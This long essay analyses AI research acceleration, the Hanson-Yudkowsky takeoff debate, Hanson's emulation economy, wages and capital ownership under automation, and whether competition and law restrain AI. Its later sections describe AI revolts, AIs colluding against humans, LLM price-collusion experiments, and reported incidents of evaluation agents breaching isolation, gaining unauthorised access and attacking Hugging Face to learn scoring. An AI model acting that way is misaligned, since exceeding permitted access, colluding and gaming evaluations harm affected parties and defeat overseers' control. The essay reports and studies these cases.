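Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen steadily. It attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

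These statements conflict less than they seem to. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do much of that work without speeding up progress, for instance if its help only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The company also had a commercial reason to sound optimistic in an interview about its products. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

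The most dramatic-looking change is the sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss, its models' error in predicting text. Broader measures of capability did not show a similar break. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model could then be much better at predicting text without gaining as much from long reasoning. The Swedish site Techkoll describes this explanation in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presented it as a hypothesis that had gone through less review than its usual reports.

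The sudden fall might also have little to do with AI doing research. gw attributes it mainly to two years of delayed human work, and adds that OpenAI had spare computing power to use once it fixed its training problems. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been enough for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. If this explanation is right, the fall partly reflects a one-time gain.

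### Whether the gains stay inside one company

Companies have become more careful about what they reveal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, because, it said, the evidence contained "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks its rivals could use the information, which Yudkowsky doubted, but it is withholding the information rather than selling it, as Hanson expected developers to do.

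Developers do disclose some information voluntarily. In a passage quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss data would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. He published it anyway because he wanted developers to agree on common limits for increasingly capable models. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve. Such curves show how fast a company is moving but reveal much less about its methods. They also don't show which company is ahead, because a model's loss depends on the text used to test it, and OpenAI tested on its own code.

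The gap between developers could be larger than their public models suggest. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public saw it. METR's chart includes several of Anthropic's internal models, and dprkay noticed that two of them have the same dates as public ones. Those two score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public models, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate. But two models are not much evidence, and Anthropic may have others that score higher.

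Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it, but the unreleased internal models rule that out. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies run their models internally with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. If that is even roughly right, a company could get far more research out of a model than its customers could from the same version.

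Outsiders may also learn of an advance late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, finds it plausible that models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That delay was less than four months, but at Anthropic's current pace it covers more than seven months of progress at the old rate.

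It is unclear whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher for Anthropic (1.9 times) than for all developers (1.4 times), but METR says this might be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. And if nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's 2024 advance reached Anthropic later, Anthropic's acceleration is a sign of that advance spreading.

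### The forecasters' records

Hanson was wrong about the speed of AI progress and mostly right about the gap between developers. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from those of the 1930s, 1960s and 1990s, when demonstrations also impressed people. He said that AI researchers with broad experience did not think they were close to human-level AI. Surveyed researchers gave estimates of 40 or 50 years, but he thought these were too short, because researchers gave estimates about twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs.

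Hanson's forecast of at least a century has not strictly failed, since only seven years have passed, but it already looks very bad. AI now does much of the work of AI research, and according to one extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, Claude will be leading that research by mid-2027. Hanson made his forecast by comparing the boom with earlier ones, a method that gave him no way to notice that this one was different.

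In 2022, Hanson wrote that current systems were "relatively close to each other in their abilities" and gradually improving. This still describes the leading developers well, and he wrote it when many people in AI safety expected something else. His prediction that AI systems would be about as specialised as human workers was less accurate. He also wrote that no current system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which was far short of a coup but makes his remark less reassuring.

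Yudkowsky has acknowledged an error in the opposite direction. In a written discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn in September 2021, he said that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had defended to Hanson. He concluded that reality could be more extreme than the part of his forecast he felt sure of. He deserves credit for taking rapid progress seriously when Hanson did not.

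However, the way deep learning advanced also counts against his earlier picture of a world of weak computers in which one project surprises everyone. Several large companies now sell capable AI to the public, and governments watch them closely. Any local explosion would have to begin among rivals that already have strong AI and a great deal of hardware.

Forecasters who expected only a small speed-up from AI have also done badly. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the automation of AI research, had predicted that AI would make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz judges that events are several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In that scenario, the leading American company's domestic competitors are three to nine months behind it, close to the actual gaps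 between developers.

### What close rivals can show about a later takeoff

Hanson's prediction could have proved wrong but held up, which is a reason to take his account of leakage seriously. Yudkowsky's prediction allowed for almost any gap between developers before an intelligence explosion, so the record does little to support it. But he can fairly reply that the record covers the wrong period. He told Tallinn that AI might improve for some time just through more computing power and longer training, before reaching a point where it could improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He expected that point to be not very far above human level, and perhaps below it.

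Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It is very uncertain whether the acceleration will compound. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models an acceleration that sustains itself without more chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks and to do the tasks it already performs with less and less computing. He thinks progress on the first is probably fast enough and progress on the second is borderline. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of his simulations.

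Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his result. Developers have the best data on this rate but publish little of it. Past measurements may also be too optimistic, because improvements that depend on scale would help less if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this effect is probably small, because he guesses that companies remeasure their progress every few months. He too asks companies to publish the figures.

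A self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not necessarily produce a single winner, since several companies could reach it within months of each other. But if research ran at ten times its old pace, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Rivals have kept up so far, but people have directed the research at every company, and nobody has yet observed how quickly an advance spreads when AIs direct it.

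## The emulation economy: many copied minds at subsistence wages

Hanson has described an economy in which copied software minds, called ems, do nearly all the work. His account runs from the race to build the first em to the wages, cities and politics of a world with trillions of them. No other critic of the singleton picture has described a competitive machine future so fully. Hanson chose ems because they would think and feel as people do, so he could apply what social scientists already know about people. But much of the economics would also hold for workers that were not human at all.

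### From the first em to a market in ems

"Emulations Go Foom", a November 2008 post in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, begins with how investors would treat emulation projects. Hanson thought that exclusive rights to an em cheaper than most human workers would be worth many trillions of dollars. But he thought nobody could raise a trillion dollars for a project with a 1 per cent chance of success, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their failures what to avoid.

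Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, but very expensive to run. The project would then look for shortcuts in the emulation, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Meanwhile, news of the success would bring the project's rivals enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the rivals to copy the method that worked. He thought the leader would be ahead by not much more than a year.

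Some project would start selling ems when they cost much less than workers in some profession. Selling ems would help information leak, but the revenue would be hard to resist. Regulators and employers might need months or years to accept ems, which would give other projects time to catch up. The first group to build an em might not be the first to sell one or to make one really cheap. Hanson concluded that the leader might earn many trillions, and that its country might become as dominant as Britain once was. Without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, he did not see how it could take over the world.

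Hanson expected the shortcuts to make ems cheaper by several orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could do this without driving the ems insane would understand them well enough to upgrade them, so the ems would soon stop being ordinary human minds. Hanson answered that the first em would probably simulate the brain in far more detail than necessary, and that most of the saving would come from omitting the excess. Carl Shulman challenged the assumption of competition, arguing that a leader could fill its project with copies of a few loyal people.

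### What an em earns

When demand for lawyers rises today, their pay rises too, because training more of them takes years. In an em economy, anyone with the right to copy a trained lawyer could profit from another copy as long as it earned more than its hardware, energy and cooling cost. Copying would continue until pay had fallen almost to that cost, which is an em's subsistence level. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson calls this outcome "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

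His reasoning can be written as a rule for the hourly wage:

w = h + T ÷ (n × c) + m

Here h is the cost of running the em for an hour, T is the cost of training it, n is the number of copies made after training, and c is the number of hours each copy works. The last term, m, is the premium the best em can charge because it is better than the next best.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human lawyer charges $60 an hour and an em costs $2 an hour to run. Training an em in law costs $50,000, and each trained copy works for 50,000 hours. Two ems copied from different people are suitable for the job and have the same costs, but one gets 5 per cent more done in an hour, so it can charge 5 per cent more than the other's cost.

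| Trained copies of each em | Training cost per hour | Hourly wage of the better em |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $3.15 |
| 10 | $0.10 | $2.21 |
| 1,000 | $0.001 | $2.10 |

Copying almost eliminates the cost of training, and competition from the second em keeps the premium small. If only one em could do the job, or if the two agreed not to compete, the price could rise to nearly $60. The rule therefore depends on the ems competing and on enough of them being willing to copy themselves.

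Most of the extra pay that clever or healthy workers earn today would also disappear, because the ablest em would be as easy to copy as any other. Employers who now hire few lawyers because lawyers are expensive would hire more of them, and fewer janitors. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects nearly all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting services once ems scanned from 1,000 people compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. In the example, pay could then be up to $8 an hour, still far below the human lawyer's $60.

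Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's reviews, asked why anyone would want so many ems. Human populations grew to the limit of their food supply because people had children, but ems have no drive to reproduce. The wage rule suggests that people would keep making copies because each new one is a profitable investment until wages reach cost. Woolsey also asked what all these ems would produce. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces the means of subsistence, which for ems are computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

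Low wages also remove most of the profit from owning ems as slaves, though they don't make slavery impossible. An owner who took everything the better em earned at 1,000 copies would keep about 10 cents an hour after paying the em's costs. Hanson considered several legal arrangements, including ems as property, as free minds that rent their hardware, and as free minds in debt to whoever made them. He thought his main conclusions depended little on which became common.

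### A thousand clans and a doubling every month

All the copies of one person form what Hanson calls a clan. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". Their members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. They would perhaps work 12 hours of each day as they experienced it, and would trust their clans more than people trust their families. Each clan would borrow money and negotiate pay as a group, and would accept legal liability for its members.

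A typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed and cost roughly 1,000 times as much as one running at human speed. Short-lived copies would do much of the work. An em would make them at the start of its workday, and they would end or retire when the day was over. Hanson thinks an em would see a copy's end as forgetting a few hours' work rather than as a death.

The em economy would grow much faster than ours, mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. Hanson's evidence includes a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also cites the pattern of past growth eras, from which he had already predicted that the economy would double every week to every month. He settled on one month for the book, and expected the em era to last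 a year or two.

If output doubled every month, it would grow about 17 million times larger in two years. At the world economy's present rate, the same growth would take about 360 years.

This makes the leader's head start more important than Hanson suggested in 2008. If one country began to double its output every month a year before any other did, its economy would grow about 4,000-fold in that year. Hanson can reply that ems would be expensive at first, and that much of the year would pass before employers accepted them. Leaks and foreign investment might also start growth elsewhere sooner. But his argument depends on at least one of these being true, because at that growth rate the leader's output would grow eightfold in just three months.

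### Caplan's objections

Caplan reviewed the book in a series of posts in June 2016 and accepted its argument about wages. He wrote that the Malthusian model had failed for human beings for centuries but would finally hold once human minds could be copied like software.

Caplan did not accept the monthly doubling, calling it Hanson's "single craziest claim". On Econlib he argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to shortages of natural resources, would slow such growth, and that humans would have to do any essential task that ems were bad at. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson answered that the same reasoning would have ruled out the change from farming to industry, and asked whether governments would really keep their obstacles when removing them might let a city or nation quickly dominate the world. Caplan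 replied that faster growth also brings new bottlenecks faster. He thought one in a million would be generous odds for monthly doubling, even if ems existed.

Caplan is right that the evidence is thin. A printer that copies itself still needs chips, metal and electricity, and an economy can't for long outgrow the slowest-growing input it needs. But one in a million is far too confident, since growth has sped up enormously before. Hanson's answer also weakens his wider case, because if a city could come to dominate the world by tolerating faster growth than its neighbours, monthly doubling could produce the single winner he thinks unlikely.

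The two economists disagreed most about what ems would be like. Caplan expected buyers to choose copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. If that wasn't enough, he thought, owners could use threats. Hanson wrote that, according to research on motivating workers, threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical jobs. Caplan pointed out that the research concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution, built a bomb quickly.

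Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for studies showing otherwise. Hansen (2016) wrote in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some statements in Hanson's quick survey of the history of slavery were wrong.

Hanson also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book. Caplan had thought at least 90 per cent of its details were wrong, and after checking he lowered this to 80 per cent. Hanson counted the same verdicts and got 63 per cent, or 31 per cent without the disagreements that came from seeing ems as robot-like. His count shows how many of the details depend on ems having ordinary human motives, though not who is right about ems. The wage rule depends much less on those motives, because obedient copies would be at least as cheap to hire as independent ones.

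Caplan complained that Hanson's language makes a comfortable future for humans sound like a defeat. In the book, Hanson calls humans "marginalized" and says robots "dominate" the world, although humans own much of it. Caplan asked whether anyone should feel bad for the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars. Hanson said he had used the words of people who complained at his talks that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action.

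### Humans as retirees

Humans would lose almost all their wages, because an employer could rent an em for less than a person needs to live on. But humans would begin the em era owning everything, including land, shares and patents. In Hanson's account, they live comfortably on their investments, far from the crowded em cities, while their share of world income slowly falls. But if output grew 17 million times and the human share fell to a thousandth, human income would still be about 17,000 times the world's whole output today. Land and other things ems can't make more of might cost far more, though.

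All of this depends on ems respecting human property. Hanson is hopeful because people today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal and financial systems that everyone relies on, and many people have retired relatives and friends. Ems might leave humans and their savings alone for the same reasons if they shared courts and banks with humans and kept their ties to them. Hanson also thinks ems would expect to retire, because minds grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience.

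Caplan replied that ems would experience millennia in one human year, and that if each em generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance over that year would be about 40 per cent. His figure implies roughly 100 generations in a year. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed and a generation lasted 25 years, there would be only 40 generations and the chance would be about 18 per cent, which is still alarming for an era expected to last a year or two. However, the calculation assumes the same risk in every generation, whereas a legal system that survives its early years may become safer. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era.

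Shulman had raised a related worry in 2008. Powerful groups often leave weaker ones alone because they can trade with or tax them, but those reasons weaken when the weaker group's work is worth less than the cost of keeping its members alive. He added that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved taking the property of an unusually prosperous minority. Hanson had asked whether his critics really could not imagine a very unequal world in which the poor majority did not immediately exterminate the rich few.

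In a closing post on Econlib, Caplan argued that the outcome depends on how human the ems are. Humans would stay in charge of politics and business if ems were robot-like, but psychologically human ems would quickly develop their own identity and probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. So Hanson's hope that humans would keep their property depends on the same human qualities in ems that worried Caplan.

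### Machine learning came first

Hanson expected ems to arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability, so ems would do most of the work for a substantial period. It now looks very unlikely that ems will come first, because AI systems that don't emulate a brain already write much of the world's software, and nobody has emulated even a mouse brain.

Schons (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. Under the report's definition, even a minimal emulation must include nearly all of a brain's neurons, an accurate map of their connections, and activity on the timescale at which neurons fire. The report identifies a lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms, because nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism neuron by neuron. Emulating the brain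 of a fruit fly or a small fish might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's.

A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away". AI might shorten that wait, but ems would then enter an economy that already had AI workers.

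The economics of copying applies to those workers too. A company trains a model once and runs as many copies as its chips allow. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a leading model at once. If a model cost $10 billion to train and 33 million copies of it worked day and night for a year, training would cost about 3.5 cents per hour of work.

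Running costs are also falling. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI worker that costs $2 an hour today would cost about 15 cents an hour a year from now. A person doing the same work equally well would have to compete with that falling price, although employers may prefer to spend the savings on better models.

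An em that was better than its rivals, or its clan, would earn the premium in the wage rule, whereas with AI the premium goes to the developer. Its size depends on how many companies sell a model good enough for the job. Hanson's world has 1,000 clans of different human origins, while a few companies now supply most of the leading AI models. A market with a hundred million AI workers could therefore have very few independent sellers.

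The parts of the book about love, religion, clan loyalty and retirement don't apply to AI systems without further argument, and neither does Hanson's main reason to expect humans to keep their property. Ems would remember being human and have human relatives, which would give them reasons to care about retired humans that AI systems would lack. AI systems might share courts and banks with humans, but somebody would have to arrange that.

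### Wages when AI can do every job

Economists have since studied the same question without brain emulation. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing can do every kind of work, at a cost that differs from task to task. If people and machines can both do a job, its output is

X = L + Q ÷ α

L is human labour, Q is the computing used, and α is the amount of computing needed to replace one unit of human labour. Wages settle at or below the value of the computing that would replace the worker, because employers will not pay more than that. This is close to Hanson's rule. The total supply of computing keeps growing while the human contribution stays fixed, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

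Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up no lower than before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they did before. If the outside economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already use everyone efficiently. This proof holds only if computing and human skill are the sole scarce inputs. In a real zone, people would also need land, energy and machines, which AI companies would bid for too. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails, but thinks the loss would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

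Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is less hopeful about scarce inputs. He uses a standard production function, Y = A × L^a × K^b, where Y is output, A is technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. If AI can do any job, adding AIs has the same effect as adding workers.

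Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is 0.6 and AIs make the labour supply 1,000 times larger while technology stays the same.

| What happens to the other inputs | Effect on the wage |
|---|---|
| Capital stays the same | Falls by 94% |
| Capital also grows 1,000-fold, and nothing else is scarce | No change |
| Capital grows 1,000-fold, but land, with an exponent of 0.1, is fixed | Falls by half |

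Better technology could make up for these losses, and in the last case it would only have to double productivity. Barnett expects this to keep wages up for years, perhaps long after AI can do every job. But technology must eventually reach physical limits, while land and energy will stay scarce. He guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In a human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers who can't afford food die and the shortage of labour pushes wages up again. AIs that need less energy than a person would remove this limit, because they could keep working for wages too low to feed a human.

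Near-term forecasts are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 per cent higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower and wages in other jobs grow faster. People are still needed for much of the work in that scenario. Wages can stay high until machines can do nearly everything, so their level during the transition is weak evidence of where they will end up.

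Some work might keep its value because customers want a person to do it. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell for Forethought, gives live music as an example. If machines made everything else so abundant that more of it hardly mattered, people might spend most of their income on human performers, and labour's share could rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell thinks this is improbable. Beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, so they would compete with performers for people's spending, and states may spend without limit on weapons to keep ahead of each other. Time is also limited, so an evening at a human concert would mean giving up far more impressive machine-made entertainment.

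### Who would own the machines

Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of income in the em economy, while in most models of AI, labour's share disappears. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from accounting. An em's pay counts as wages, even though the em spends nearly all of it on hardware, energy and cooling. An AI system doesn't receive a wage, so the same money counts as income from capital. A human without a job has to own part of that capital or depend on someone who does.

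In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that wages will collapse but that most people will become far better off through investments and other income. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work.

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) examines who owns capital now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42 per cent held no shares. Many poorer households have most of their wealth in a house, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares. Hanson's retirees could therefore be very rich as a group even if many had nothing.

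Inequality used to partly correct itself, because more machines made each worker more productive, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine. Once machines can replace workers, this no longer happens, and whoever starts with the most capital and saves the most pulls further ahead. The most profitable new companies may also stay closed to ordinary savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would lose their usual way of catching up, which has been to import machines for underused workers to operate.

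Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital. They think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But owners can move new investment to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5 per cent a year, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 per cent, this takes less than a year. A government that wanted to support people who had lost their wages would need other countries to tax capital too, even though those countries would be competing for the same factories.

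## Competition and law as limits on harm from AI

People could live off their capital only if the AIs, and whoever controls them, did not take it. Hanson thinks that what protects people from each other now would also protect them from AIs. Competitors limit what anyone can get away with, customers and workers can leave, and courts punish theft and make people pay for damage. He made this case in his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* and again in the 2023 Quillette essay.

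### Harm through ordinary roles

People mostly help and hurt each other as customers and suppliers, workers and employers, citizens and politicians, or members of opposing armies. Hanson expects AIs to replace people in these roles and to do most of their good and harm there. An employer or landlord can exploit people only until they switch to another, and each army has to consider the armies that might oppose it. Hanson argues that AIs may be cleverer than the people they replace, but they will have equally clever competitors, and people will have AI advisers. He makes the same argument about propaganda. Teams of advertisers and video-game designers have long been able to outwit individuals, who protect themselves by listening to many competing persuaders and asking other teams whom to believe.

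His main example is a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

The example works because the fault is obvious, the firm itself loses money, and another scheduler is available. Suppose instead that the AI sent every car on time but secretly shared passengers' travel records. The passengers would still arrive, so neither they nor the firm would have much reason to investigate. If every scheduling product ran on the same model, a replacement might have the same fault.

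In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson argued that nearly every business tracks its revenue in detail, so a firm that was losing customers would quickly look into the reason. A reader who had written a good deal of software replied that companies often can't tell which fault lost them which sale. Companies tend to catch bugs in payment and registration pages, which they watch closely, but miss many elsewhere. The reader also said that customers find it expensive to switch and seldom have more than a few comparable products to choose from. An AI planning a takeover, the reader added, would be unlikely to reduce its company's revenue by misbehaving beforehand.

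Hanson accepts that competition sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, or to hurt everyone a little through pollution, but he calls such cases rare. Pollution is common, however, and it is the standard example of competition failing to limit harm, because a firm that pays to clean up can lose business to one that doesn't. His argument is therefore much stronger for harms to an AI's own customers than for harms to strangers.

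### An AI revolt as a coup

A harder case for Hanson is an AI that runs the whole taxi firm and stops obeying its investors, or one that runs an army and stops obeying the government. He grants that the AI could do substantial damage before the investors or the government cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes rebel too, and he thinks the usual precautions against them are mostly good enough. He also sees little danger to outsiders, since one firm's owners lose nothing when another firm's managers rebel. He asks why anyone should worry more about an AI taking over a firm or army than about a group of people doing so.

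In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson says that humans as a whole would do fine if each venture were only a small part of the world. One answer is that coups in different ventures might not be independent. A human plot in one company rarely spreads to a thousand others, because the plotters would have to recruit people in each. But if a thousand companies used copies of one AI model, the same flaw could make all the copies rebel in the same circumstances. The number of independent ventures would then depend on the number of different models, which is much smaller than the number of firms.

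Hanson complained in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people fear unaligned AIs far more than unaligned humans, because they presume that humans share more of their values, but can't explain much about why. Another answer, which doesn't depend on values, is that AI rebels might not need people after they win. A general who seizes a country still needs soldiers, farmers and taxpayers, so he has to keep most of the population alive and working. An AI could use automated factories and weapons instead.

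The comparison also fits firms better than armies, because customers can leave a taxi company after its managers rebel, while few citizens can leave a country after a military coup.

### Making owners pay

Hanson relies on liability, the legal duty to pay for damage, to deal with accidents that hurt bystanders. He says people worry less about other people's cars, planes and nuclear power plants when the owners can show they have enough insurance to cover the losses. He would extend liability law, and perhaps require insurance, where an AI's failure might hurt outsiders more than its maker.

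The insurance requirement matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so removing the risk would be worth up to that much a year. If the company has only $1 billion, its own expected loss is $1 million a year, so it has little reason to spend more than that. An insurer that had to pay the full $100 billion would charge at least $100 million a year and would probably insist on inspecting the AI.

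This could work well for large accidents, but not for the largest. Since 1957 the United States has capped what the nuclear industry, one of Hanson's examples, must pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the worst cases. No insurer could pay for a disaster that killed much of the population, and there might be no court left to order the payment.

Hanson has also proposed "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which individuals, or benefactors on their behalf, would buy. It would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs, from a worldwide portfolio of things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. Because the portfolio is worldwide, the insurance could pay out even if the AI economy grew mostly in other countries or capital moved to where taxes were lower. Either could undermine the basic income that some people want local governments to fund by taxing AI.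 People would have to buy the insurance before the change, and courts would still have to enforce it afterwards.

### Would AIs side with each other?

Hanson's case depends on AIs checking one another. Yudkowsky argued in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that they might not, because AIs as a group could get far ahead of people even if no AI ever got far ahead of the others. Humans would then be slow and defenceless and contribute nothing, so cutting them out of the legal system would benefit every AI and be "a trivial coordination problem". He thought AIs could also enforce an agreement to exclude humans more easily than people could enforce a similar one, because an AI could watch all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers.

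He added that human economies depend on a sense of honour that AIs might lack. He wrote that police in failed states stop buses to collect bribes, but that completely selfish police would shoot the passengers and rob the bodies, unless they expected to collect more bribes from the same people later.

Hanson replied that most economists would disagree. Selfish beings would have to spend somewhat more on policing, but they could still run a global economy, because cooperation on that scale depends on institutions such as courts and property rights. AIs would need those institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and he thought it would be hard to exterminate humans while preserving the institutions. He also asked why an AI should be completely selfish just because nobody had specially designed it to be friendly. In the Quillette essay he wrote that AIs would have to think and act roughly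 like humans to fill jobs made for humans.

History doesn't fully support Hanson's point about institutions. American courts before the Civil War enforced contracts and protected property among free people while treating millions of enslaved people as property. A legal system can exclude a group for generations and still work well for everyone else, as long as it is clear who belongs to the group, and the line between humans and AIs would be very clear.

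But some AIs might have reason to object. An older model that newer ones had overtaken would be in much the same position as humans, and might fear being next. That would matter only if older models had something to lose and enough power to resist.

How well the law limits harm also depends on who enforces it. Hanson says people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval. If AIs did most of the work of police, prosecutors and soldiers, the threat of punishment would depend on whether those AIs would act against other AIs on behalf of people.

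### Experiments on collusion

Experiments on pricing provide some evidence on whether AIs compete when they are supposed to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for rival products in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each copy was given the past prices and its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its own later use, and set a new price. The copies couldn't message each other, and their instructions were to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

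Each product in this market costs $1 to supply. Ordinary competition leads to a price of about $1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about $1.92. The two copies settled on prices above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the wording of their instructions. Prices were lower when the instructions pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Judging by their notes, the copies kept prices high partly to avoid a price war.

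Other researchers have found similar behaviour in different markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, let language models decide how much of several goods to produce, and found that they could divide the market by each concentrating on particular goods. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that sellers in a simulated auction colluded more when they could message each other. How much they tended to collude also varied with the model and with pressure from supervisors.

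These experiments show that AIs in competing roles don't always compete, even when nobody tells them to cooperate. That weakens Hanson's assumption that rivals will automatically protect customers. High prices are a mild harm, though, and human firms fix prices too. The AIs were also following instructions to make money for their own side, and joining other AIs against their owners would be different.

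In August 2026, METR described a case closer to that second kind in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. During an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not siding with other AIs against people.

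All the agents came from one developer, so METR's findings provide little evidence about whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would cooperate against people. The findings are still a reason not to rely on copies of one developer's AI to check each other. A company that uses one copy of a model to do its accounts and another to audit them may have much less protection than it thinks. Using a competitor's model as the auditor would be closer to the situation Hanson describes, but the pricing results are a reason to test that arrangement too.

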